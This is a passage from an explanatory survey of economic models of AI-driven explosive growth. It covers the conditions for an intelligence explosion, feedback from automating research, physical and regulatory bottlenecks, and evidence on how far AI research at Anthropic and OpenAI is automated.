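With φ = 0, research needs 1 percent more capital and gets 1.5 percent. The ratio is 1.5, and output becomes infinite in finite time. With φ = −2, research needs 3 percent and still gets only 1.5. The ratio is 0.5, and growth slows down even though no human researcher is holding it back. The dividing line is φ = −0.5. (In the corrected copy of the paper on his website, Charles Jones marks the last step of the original proof as wrong and credits Philip Trammell with a correct one. The condition itself stands.)

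The available evidence points to the second case. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Bloom and colleagues for the whole US economy that corresponds to φ = −2 when λ is one. The first equation also makes explosion easier to reach by setting σ between capital and labor in goods production to one. If σ is below one, labor limits the production of goods, extra capital eventually adds almost nothing, and *k* is in effect zero. Explosion then requires φ to be above zero, so each discovery must make the next one easier.

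In the workshop slides *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) give an example of how the search for ideas can prevent explosive growth. Each research attempt produces an idea of random quality, and only an idea better than the best so far adds to knowledge. Suppose that whenever the best idea doubles in quality, the chance of beating it falls by a factor of four. Improvements are then a quarter as likely but twice as large, so average progress per attempt halves. If the number of research machines doubles along with knowledge, they add the same amount of knowledge each year, and the growth rate halves each time knowledge doubles.

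Trammell and Korinek describe two other limits. Some experiments may have to follow one another, so a million extra researchers would help little. Competition could also reduce the incentive to innovate, because an innovator profits only until someone comes up with something better. If automated research shortened that period toward zero, firms would have little reason to fund research. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues describe a case in which machines speed up the first of two research steps, people lose the incentive to do the second, and growth falls.

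With φ = −2, automating research would still produce a temporary surge. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That stock has been doubling about every ten months. At that rate, six more doublings would take five years and multiply the virtual workforce by 64. If total research effort rose by the same factor and stayed there, knowledge would eventually be about four times (the cube root of 64) as high as it would otherwise be. The long-run effect on growth is much smaller. In the version where labor limits goods production and the population grows by 1 percent a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology from a third of a percent to half a percent a year.

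A surge of that size could still be enough to develop machines that do the remaining work in producing goods. Trammell and Korinek suggest that automated research could have a lasting effect by bringing full automation forward. They also give reasons why it might set off an explosion even if producing goods always requires people. Automated research could face weaker diminishing returns than human research, for example because developers could run many copies of the most capable system.

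### Why automating goods as well removes the obstacle

If machines do every task in producing goods, *k* is 1. The factor (1 − *k*) in the denominator is then zero, so the condition holds for any value of φ.

At *k* = 1, capital can grow without new knowledge. In the earlier example it grows by 5 percent a year at a fixed level of technology, so automated research gets 5 percent more machines every year. With φ = −2, knowledge can then keep growing at about a third of that rate, or 1.7 percent a year. Better technology makes each machine more productive, so capital grows faster than 5 percent, research expands faster, and the growth of knowledge speeds up too. Diminishing returns slow this process but can't stop it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating both goods and research gives a Type II explosion for any constant strength of diminishing returns.

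If the number of technologies to discover were limited, *A* would eventually stop rising. Growth would then settle at the rate at which the machines could reproduce themselves, which could still be far above 2 percent.

In these models, full automation of goods is therefore the more important threshold, although discussions of AI often focus on research.

### From the models to growth above 30 percent

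The best-known forecasts in this tradition define explosive growth differently from the models. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it as growth in gross world product above 30 percent a year, as do Erdil and Besiroglu. A large one-time gain could keep growth above that threshold for a decade without the growth rate rising indefinitely.

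Davidson's case, as Erdil and Besiroglu summarize it, is that for most of history before 1900, more output allowed more people to survive, and more people came up with more ideas, which raised output again, so growth accelerated over the centuries. This loop stopped around 1900 because richer families no longer had more children, so extra output no longer increased the supply of labor. AI that can replace workers would restart the loop, with machines in place of the additional people. Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30 percent, provided that sufficiently advanced AI is developed.

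This long record is the closest thing to a precedent for an economy in which all the main inputs can be accumulated, and it makes the last 150 years look like a special case. But economists disagree about how reliable the data are for the distant past, and growth in those centuries was far below today's rate. The record supports the idea that such a loop accelerates growth, but it gives little reason to expect 30 percent growth in particular.

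Erdil and Besiroglu use the same distinction to answer the argument from precedent. They agree that electricity, cars and computers did not accelerate growth and that a new technology usually won't either. Fusion power, for example, would be valuable, but they don't expect it to cause explosive growth. They make an exception for AI that can do nearly all human work, because labor is the one major input to production that reinvestment can't increase, and none of the earlier technologies changed that.

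They also calculate whether digital workers could multiply fast enough without any technical progress. In their model, growth exceeds 30 percent if the cost of building one digital worker is below

$150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

One estimate puts the human brain at 10^15 operations per second. At the hardware prices Erdil and Besiroglu used in 2023, matching that would cost about $15,000, and a saving rate of 20 percent would be enough. Western countries have saved about that much in the past.

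The result is sensitive to cost. A higher estimate for the brain, 10^16 operations, raises the price to $150,000, and the economy would have to save all its income. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and if that continued, the tenfold gap would close in about eight years. Robots are a harder problem. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot costs around $100,000 but don't include it in the calculation. If every digital worker needed one, the required saving rate would be about 83 percent. Mass production would make robots cheaper, and office work doesn't need them, but the calculation is much more convincing for work at a computer than for the whole economy.

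### Land, energy and physical limits

Once machines do every task, natural resources could become the main constraint on growth. People can build more computers and factories, but they can't make more land, and the supply of energy and minerals is limited.

Trammell and Korinek examine a case in which a fixed resource earns 5 percent of all income, more than natural resources earn today. In their model, long-run growth equals the growth rate of technology divided by the income share of inputs that nobody can accumulate. That share is now about two-thirds, mostly labor, so if technology improves by 1.2 percent a year, the economy grows by 1.8 percent. Fully automating the production of goods reduces the share to one-twentieth and raises growth more than tenfold, to 24 percent. The fixed resource prevents the growth rate from rising further as long as technology improves at a constant pace.

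If machines also do the research, even this limit no longer applies. When φ = −2, the explosion condition holds whenever *k* is above two-thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu reach nearly the same figure, 0.68. Land and other fixed inputs would have to account for about a third of production to prevent an explosion.

Both results assume that σ between the resource and everything else is one. If it is below one, land would take the position labor has now, with a rising share of income and growing influence over total output. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates of σ for energy that are well below one in the short run and significantly higher in the long run. They expect such a resource limit to end the acceleration eventually, but only after a substantial period of faster growth.

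How long that period could last depends on how much energy and land are still available. People consume energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Land is more limited. Erdil and Besiroglu report that about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are built up. If each unit of output kept needing as much built-up land as it does now, output could grow about 67-fold. Explosive growth of 30 percent a year could therefore continue for 16 years, or longer if people learned to use land more efficiently.

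There may also be bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. Growth rates have risen by a factor of about 30 since the agricultural era, and one major new limit, population growth, appeared during that time. Erdil and Besiroglu derive from this a 40 percent chance that another will appear before growth rates rise another tenfold. They lower that figure after looking at land, energy and capital individually. But an estimate based on a single past bottleneck can't be precise, and checking the known candidates does little to rule out unknown ones.

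Natural laws, such as the thermodynamic limit on power plants, are a weaker objection for the coming century. If power is essential, that limit rules out infinite output. But a fully automated economy could still build more power plants of the existing kind, so growth could be fast until sites or fuel ran out.

### Regulation and the demand for human work

There are several other reasons why *a* might never reach 1. A law could require a human judge or doctor. AI might remain too unreliable to work without supervision, which Erdil and Besiroglu discuss as a problem of alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Or customers might want a person even when a machine does the job better. Chess programs can beat every human player, but people still pay to watch human tournaments. Trammell and Korinek give childcare, sports, the arts and religious services as other examples.

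Each of these would keep a ceiling on output, which can be calculated with the formula from the start of this section. If 25 percent of tasks stay with people and σ is one-third, output can rise eightfold. Growth of 30 percent a year would reach that limit in eight years. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this case pessimistic. They think people would insist on human providers for 5 to 10 percent of tasks, and they put σ for consumers at 0.7. With those values, output can rise by a factor of 2,000 to 20,000.

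Most of that optimism comes from the assumed value of σ. With 10 percent of tasks reserved for people, the ceiling is about 2,000 times current output at σ = 0.7 but only 27 times at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer. Even 27-fold growth would have no precedent in such a short time, but spread over 50 years it would average only about 7 percent a year. A lasting preference for human work would thus cap output but still allow a very large one-time gain.

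The outcome also depends on where in the economy human tasks remain. Trammell and Korinek describe a case in which machines can build more machines without help but consumer services still need people. The number of machines then explodes, while consumption grows only as fast as people become more productive at their part of the work. Income statistics could look fairly normal while energy use, chip production and military strength changed very quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu cite this as a reason not to take much comfort from a bottleneck in consumer demand.

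Regulation could also delay deployment. Large training runs need so much computing power that governments can find and restrict them, and Erdil and Besiroglu think that visible AI failures might frighten people into action. They still think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because restrictions would have to hold in all major countries for decades while the hardware and software needed to evade them became cheaper. They cite the precedent of England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers evaded the bans from the 1780s on, and the government had abandoned them by the 1840s.

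The English case is a poor match for much of this objection because England was trying to keep technology from foreigners while using it freely at home. A rule that requires a doctor to sign off on treatment is different because the government enforces it on hospitals within its own borders and doctors have an interest in keeping it. Rules like that could last even if international limits on AI development failed. As with other barriers to automation, their effect would depend on how many tasks they left to people.

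Slow automation could also keep growth below Davidson's threshold. A 10,000-fold increase in output averages 12 percent a year if spread over 80 years and 30 percent if spread over 35. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the transition would take 80 years and regard 30 to 40 years as the slow end of the plausible range. But even 12 percent a year would be about six times the historical US rate, so growth could fall short of Davidson's definition and still break from the old pattern.

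Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections and rate each of them unlikely or very unlikely to prevent explosive growth. But if five of the objections were independent and each had a 20 percent chance of being decisive, there would be a 67 percent chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are correlated, since very capable AI would help with all of them and a low σ strengthens several of them together. They put the probability of explosive growth this century at about even if AI can do most or all human work. They also warn against high confidence, because the forecast applies growth models to conditions in which nobody has been able to test them.

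## The view that the strength of feedback matters more than the last task

Reaching *a* = 1 does not guarantee an explosion, because diminishing returns can slow down even fully automated research. Several papers from 2026 therefore base the threshold on how much each advance in AI contributes to the next. In their models, an explosion can happen while people still do part of the research, and may not happen even after machines have taken over all of it.

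### Adding up the loops

Cunningham and colleagues measure feedback with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. *A* now stands for the efficiency of AI algorithms, so it doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability.

Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, so the systems contribute more to research. Each effect is a feedback loop whose strength is the product of the elasticities along it. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than one, AI progress speeds up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

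A made-up example shows why the dividing line is one. Suppose algorithms become 1 percent more efficient. Researchers can build on the better algorithms, which directly raises the amount of improvement per year by 0.4 percent. AI systems also become 0.5 percent more capable, and each percent of capability raises yearly improvement by 0.8 percent, which adds another 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 percent. Yearly improvement rises by 0.8 percent in total, but it would have to rise by 1 percent to keep *A* growing at the same percentage rate, so growth slows. If the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months, the second takes almost 14 and the eleventh takes 48.

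Now suppose that each 1 percent gain in capability raises yearly improvement by 1.6 percent. The loop through AI then contributes 0.8, and the total is 1.2. The second doubling takes a little over 10 months, and the eleventh takes 3. Infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. If the total were exactly 1, every doubling would take 12 months.

The condition that Aghion and colleagues derived for automated research is a special case of this rule, in which the feedback loop runs from ideas to output to capital and back to research. Cunningham and colleagues' version is more general because it doesn't require machines to do all the research. They roughly estimate that feedback in AI research is currently below the threshold but getting stronger.

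### Why feedback can weaken

The share automated, *a*, doesn't appear in the sum, but it affects how much a more capable AI speeds up research. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, with σ at one half, and AI does one of them. When people and AI do equal amounts of work, 1 percent more work by AI raises total research effort by 0.5 percent. When AI does ten times as much as people, the same increase raises it by only 0.09 percent, because the human task now limits research. In the example above, a drop of that size would reduce the total from 1.2 to about 0.55, and the acceleration would end.

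Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration like this a growth spurt, and they think AI's uneven abilities make growth spurts likely. For example, training a model might involve two processes that each use half of the computation. If AI eliminated the computation for one of them, overall efficiency would only double. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. If the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, nobody can make them more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where people can check a result easily, as with making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new kinds of models.

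An acceleration could also be confined to the abilities that AI research needs. Suppose the total feedback is 1.2, but each percent of progress in algorithms shrinks the effect of further progress on other abilities by 0.3 percent. Progress in algorithms then speeds up, while progress in those other abilities slows down, because 1.2 − 0.3 is less than one. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration like this is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it to extend to mathematics and programming, where results are also easy to check.

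### An explosion without full automation

When AI does a fixed set of research tasks, the remaining tasks eventually weaken the feedback loop. Tadepalli asks what happens if AI keeps taking over more tasks but never takes over all of them.

Most earlier models of AI progress add up all research effort into a single total, so a large enough number of weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The new model instead divides research into tasks with σ below one. The number of human researchers and the amount of computing power are fixed, and AI progress has two effects:

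- Capability increases, meaning that the share of tasks only people can do, 1 − *a*, shrinks toward zero without reaching it.
- Efficiency increases, meaning that AI does more work per unit of computing power on the tasks it has taken over.

The table shows why an explosion requires both. It applies the model to a laboratory with 100 human researchers and σ = 0.5. Each entry is the laboratory's total research effort, measured in human researchers.

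| AI's total capacity for work | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 researchers | 360 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9,000 researchers | 396 | 5,300 | 9,100 |
| 90,000 researchers | 400 | 9,200 | 84,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in efficiency raises research effort from 360 to 400. The 100 people still have to do the other half, which caps research effort at 400.

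More capability doesn't help for long either. If the computers can do the work of 900 researchers, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90 to 99 percent adds nothing, because the laboratory already gets the full 1,000 researchers' worth of work from its people and computers. The same computing power would just be spread over more tasks. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth among AI researchers. Without these gains, the AI workforce stops growing, and a fixed workforce can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

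In the idea production function, each 1 percent of progress means that research effort must grow by β/λ percent to keep the growth rate constant. Suppose the same 1 percent of progress raises AI's work per unit of computing power by η percent and shrinks the human-only share by μ percent. Progress then explodes if and only if both of these conditions hold:

efficiency: η > β/λ

capability: μ/(1 − σ) > β/λ

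For example, suppose λ and β equal one, so research effort has to double each time the technology doubles. Suppose also that each doubling multiplies AI's work by 2.3 and cuts the human-only share by about a third. At σ = 0.5, the human ceiling then also rises by a factor of 2.3. Both factors exceed two, so progress accelerates. If each doubling cut the human-only share by only a quarter, the ceiling would rise by a factor of about 1.8, and growth would eventually slow however efficient AI became.

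This model is a counterexample to the idea that explosive growth requires *a* = 1. People do some of the research at every date, and progress still becomes infinite in finite time. But the result depends on the human-only share continuing to shrink forever. If 5 percent of research tasks always needed people, total effort at σ = 0.5 could never exceed 400 times what the human researchers could do alone. That would allow a very large speed-up, but no explosion.

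Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that laboratories use for experiments. If experiments are a bottleneck, an explosion is harder to reach than the two conditions suggest. The model also counts AI with better judgment than any human about what to study as only an efficiency gain, an omission that makes an explosion look harder to reach. Using recent data, Tadepalli finds that capability is probably growing fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency is close to the borderline.

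### When the human share of the economy approaches zero

Jones and Tonetti examine a similar case for the whole economy. In the forward-looking part of their model, research uses the same goods as everything else, so automating production also automates research. They consider three long-run possibilities.

If people must always do some tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5 percent a year. If machines can do every task, growth explodes. In an intermediate case, machines become less and less suited to the remaining tasks and are useless at the last one. People's share of tasks then shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, and capital's share of income settles at about 36 percent, close to its current level.

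In this middle case, the outcome depends on an index of increasing returns, which measures the strength of feedback in the whole economy:

index = (λ/β) × (effect of ideas on people + s/(1 − s) × effect of ideas on machines)

Here *s* is capital's share of income, and each effect is the percentage by which a 1 percent increase in ideas makes people or machines more productive at their tasks. The factor *s*/(1 − *s*) accounts for the loop in which better machines raise output and people invest part of the extra output in more machines. With λ = 1 and β = 3, the first factor is one-third. Jones and Tonetti assume that a 1 percent increase in ideas makes people 0.5 percent more productive, and calculate the index for two future scenarios.

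In one version, machines continue to improve as they have in US private business. A 1 percent increase in ideas makes them 4.13 percent better, and the index is 0.95. Because this is below one, growth settles at a constant rate, given by

long-run growth = index × population growth / (1 − index)

If the population grows by 1 percent a year, long-run growth is 19 percent, but the economy takes a very long time to get there. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be with constant growth.

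The other version assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer sector. A 1 percent increase in ideas then makes machines almost 10 percent better, and the index is 2.06. Growth explodes even if the population is constant. Growth starts at 4.2 percent a year, more than twice the historical rate, so this version describes a hypothetical economy. It passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060. Jones and Tonetti stress how slow this is for an index above two. Weak links delay the explosion by about 40 years.

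The 19 percent figure for private business is much less certain than it looks, because small changes in the index have large effects on growth when the index is close to one. An index of 0.90 would give long-run growth of 9 percent, and 0.98 would give 49 percent. Jones and Tonetti also offer a quick approximation based on the pace of automation and current growth. It gives an index of about 0.98, which they round to one, the value at which any population growth would make growth explode. If the population stopped growing, however, growth with an index of 0.95 would eventually fall to zero.

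The model only partly supports the view that the strength of feedback matters more than the last task. If machines eventually do every task, growth explodes even in the private business version, but if people always do 3 percent of tasks, it doesn't explode even in the computer version. The formula for the index suggests that the last task matters a great deal because it determines how strong the feedback becomes. As machines take over the last tasks, capital's share approaches one and *s*/(1 − *s*) rises without limit, which pushes the index above one. If some tasks always need people, capital's share falls toward zero and the index falls well below one.

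### Spillovers between technologies

Progress in one technology often depends on progress in others. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software developers run more experiments. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) analyze networks of technologies linked in this way, along with the feedback loops that run through the economy. They find that growth becomes explosive if all these loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

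The calculation starts with a table of elasticities, which lists how much a 1 percent improvement in each technology adds to yearly progress in every technology. The table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number, measures the strength of the whole network, and growth explodes if it exceeds one.

The condition is easy to check with two technologies. Suppose software's effect on its own progress is 0.6 and chips' effect on theirs is 0.5, so neither can accelerate alone. These effects fall short of one by 0.4 and 0.5, and the shortfalls multiply to 0.20. Growth explodes if the two technologies' effects on each other multiply to more than 0.20. If chips' effect on software is 0.3 and software's effect on chips is 0.5, the product is 0.15 and progress slows. If both effects are 0.5, the product is 0.25 and both technologies accelerate, though someone who studied either one alone would conclude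 that an explosion was impossible.

The economy adds further feedback loops. Better AI raises output, and people can invest part of the extra output in computing power and data, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues note that this can also happen inside a single company, when revenue from a better model pays for more chips. This loop within a company doesn't require better algorithms, and they think it is already happening. They expect the loops through the whole economy to work more slowly than those inside AI research.

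Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years if machines do all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. This result depends heavily on current trends continuing, and it assumes full automation of at least one kind of research.

Davidson and colleagues find that weak links don't rule out such a scenario if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Tadepalli's capability condition gives a rough idea of the speed required. For each percent by which research effort has to grow, the human-only share must shrink by more than (1 − σ) percent. This threshold is 0.5 percent at σ = 0.5 and 0.7 percent at σ = 0.3, so automation must be faster when weak links are stronger (lower σ).

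Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain an acceleration on its own: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for expanding chip production. These odds are based on mathematical work by two members of the same team, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, but they are judgments rather than measurements. They illustrate how an acceleration could happen even if the software loop turned out to be too weak.

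The same reasoning explains why fully automating the production of goods has such a large effect in the models of the previous section. With full automation and a constant saving rate, 1 percent more capital leads to 1 percent more new capital, so this feedback loop has a strength of exactly one even without better technology. Any further feedback through automated research raises the total above one, which produces the explosive growth that Trammell and Korinek find.

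### Full automation without an explosion

Contrary to I. J. Good's claim, fully automating AI research does not guarantee an intelligence explosion if the amount of computing power is fixed. If each doubling of efficiency lets machines do twice as much research but makes the next doubling three times as hard to find, each doubling will take longer than the last.

AI research could still speed up greatly. For example, algorithms might be doubling in efficiency every year when full automation suddenly makes progress ten times as fast. If total feedback is only 0.5, efficiency rises about 20-fold in the first year instead of doubling. Progress then slows, returning to its old pace two years and seven months after automation. By then efficiency has risen 100-fold, compared with about sixfold on the old trend.

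In the earlier example with feedback of 1.2, progress started at the old pace, with no sudden boost, and a 100-fold improvement took more than four and a half years. A speed-up that fades can therefore bring faster progress in its first few years than an explosion does, and observers might not be able to tell which was under way.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden 2025) treats the size of the initial speed-up and the returns to later research as separate factors. A third factor is how far algorithms are from the limits of what is physically possible, since even a true explosion would end there. Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year. The fading speed-up above also exceeds that threshold, with more than four years of progress in its first twelve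 months. The difference between the two may hardly matter to a government or company that has to react within a year, but it matters a great deal for long-run growth.

A shortage of computing power could also stop better algorithms from producing more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which algorithms beyond a certain level are useful only on larger computers. Automated researchers could then keep finding better algorithms, but AI systems would stop improving until someone built more data centers. Past progress has favored large-scale training, which is consistent with this case, but developers may have looked for algorithms that suited large computers because they expected their computers to keep growing. With a fixed amount of computing power, they might find other kinds.

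### When the precedent should still hold

On this view, the precedent of steady growth depends on feedback staying below one, as it has in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

The table below applies the argument to AI research. Whether economic growth also changes depends on how far AI progress spreads to the rest of the economy. A steady growth rate can also be far above 2 percent. For example, an economy with an index of 0.95 would eventually grow by 19 percent a year. Full automation of goods belongs in the right-hand column if technology also responds to the growth of output, because machines that build machines already have a feedback strength of one.

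| | Feedback below one | Feedback above one |
|---|---|---|
| People still do part of AI research | The precedent should hold. Lasting progress needs more researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. | The precedent should fail for as long as the human-only share keeps shrinking fast enough. |
| Machines do all AI research | The precedent should hold in the long run, but possibly only after a large speed-up that lasts for years. | The precedent should fail until progress approaches a physical limit or another bottleneck weakens the feedback. |

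## Evidence on whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Nobody has directly measured the strength of feedback in AI research. Economists estimate it from laboratories' reports about themselves, records of hiring and computer prices, and the history of older software. Two papers from autumn 2026 use such data to calibrate models of the whole feedback loop. One finds that feedback is currently below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and the other finds that it is almost exactly at the threshold in the long run.

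### How much of AI research is automated

Anthropic publishes the most detailed measure. Two of its employees, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, divided the company's research on AI models into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Their main finding is that the share of work that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "leads" rose from about 1 percent early in 2026 to 26 percent in August. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe such work in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as work that AI completes by itself with only high-level human supervision.

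Anthropic reported this figure itself and notes that it used its own models to make the ratings. It published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the task list to calibrate a model of AI research. Outsiders also can't tell whether the 26 percent includes the steps that limit the pace of research or mostly routine ones.

OpenAI's September post, *Research acceleration* (2026), describes progress toward an automated AI researcher. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that the company says it has built an "automated research intern", meaning agents that handle well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That number measures how long agents run, not how much they achieve. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's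 research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI also acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026). Safety concerns could therefore keep people involved in research that machines can do.

Published attempts to automate a whole research project have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. Cunningham and colleagues cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who reported in 2026 on four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

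The table shows these results alongside other measures that Chan et al. and Cunningham et al. collected. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

| Measure | Result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's approved code written by AI | from a few percent (January 2025) to over 80% (May 2026) | Anthropic |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | about 8 times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
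| Productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview | about 4 times | survey of Anthropic's own staff |
| Anthropic's AI research led by Claude | 26% (August 2026) | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (August 2026) | OpenAI |
| Productivity gain from AI, technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | workers' own estimates, in a METR survey |

AI's contribution looks largest on the measures furthest from finished research. Lines of code have risen much more than people's estimates of their own productivity, which may also be too high. Weak links would produce this pattern. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude writes more code.

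AI is also uneven at research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Models are getting better at judging what to do next, which many people expected to remain a human strength. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

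Experiments would be more reliable than surveys, but the available ones are old. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced software developers and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. AI made them less productive. The tools have changed a lot since then, and METR's larger follow-up in late 2025 was inconclusive. METR said developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and did not report their time reliably.

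### Whether computing power limits AI research

Automation could supply an enormous number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one benchmark, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. If expert-level AI needed no more computing power than today's systems, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

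These researchers would also need computing power for experiments, because testing a new training method usually means training a model with it. If the stock of computers is fixed, it limits the number of experiments, and extra researchers may add little. Benjamin Jones describes this kind of research bottleneck. Its strength depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power.

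*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates this elasticity from the choices of four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data contain 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one laboratory in one year. The method relies on the large fall in the price of computing power relative to wages. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing power. If a laboratory keeps the same amount of computing power per employee, σ is zero. If it doubles that amount, σ is one, and if it more than doubles it, σ is above one.

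Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, is 2.58. This makes the two good substitutes, so a small team with many chips could do the work of a large team with few. When they instead assume that research depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models, the estimate falls to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

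A made-up example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spend a growing share of their research budgets on it. They are using more of the cheaper input in place of others, so σ must be above one. But suppose the largest training run also grows a thousandfold. A full-scale experiment now uses a thousand times as much computing power, so it costs a hundred times as much relative to wages. Laboratories are then spending a larger share on something that has become more expensive, which suggests they can't easily replace it and σ must be below one.

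Whether software alone could drive an explosion depends heavily on which of the two versions is correct. If σ is above one, fully automated research accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, meaning that extra effort more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below one, acceleration would require a negative β. Progress would then speed up even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

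Neither estimate is secure. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changes the result, which should not happen if the baseline version is correct. The version with experiments depends on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing power each laboratory used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-scale experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

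Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for the same company and year, with experiments using 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing and final training runs using 10 percent. A constant error in the ratio would not affect the estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over time would.

When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently, their baseline estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line between substitutes and complements. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran, but this check is more damaging than that description suggests.

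Laboratories might also avoid the bottleneck by learning more from small experiments. If a test at one-thousandth of full scale predicted the full-scale result, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many tests. Researchers already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might get better at it. But many past advances would have been hard to recognize in small tests. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older models with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale.

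### How much progress extra research effort buys

If computing power is not a bottleneck, the outcome of full automation depends on the returns to software research, λ/β. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. At 0.5, doubling effort raises efficiency by about 40 percent, and at 2 it quadruples efficiency. Fully automated research accelerates if the ratio is above one, because each doubling of efficiency then supplies more than enough AI labor for the next.

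Tadepalli compares a new estimate with earlier ones by several groups. Ege Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs, for which long records exist. Davidson and Houlden studied computer vision, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied computer vision and language models separately.

| Estimate | Software | Returns to research | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
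| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Four of the five central estimates are above one, but only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models has an interval that excludes values below one. Language models are also the most relevant field, so this estimate would be the best evidence for an explosion if the measurement were reliable.

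Chan and colleagues give several reasons to doubt Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field, which leaves out people in neighboring fields whose work also helped. This could make the estimate too high or too low. A more serious problem is that software and computing power improved together. Some software advances work only on large computers, so some of the progress attributed to software research also required more chips. If half of the measured progress in language models depended on bigger computers, the estimate would fall to about 0.95.

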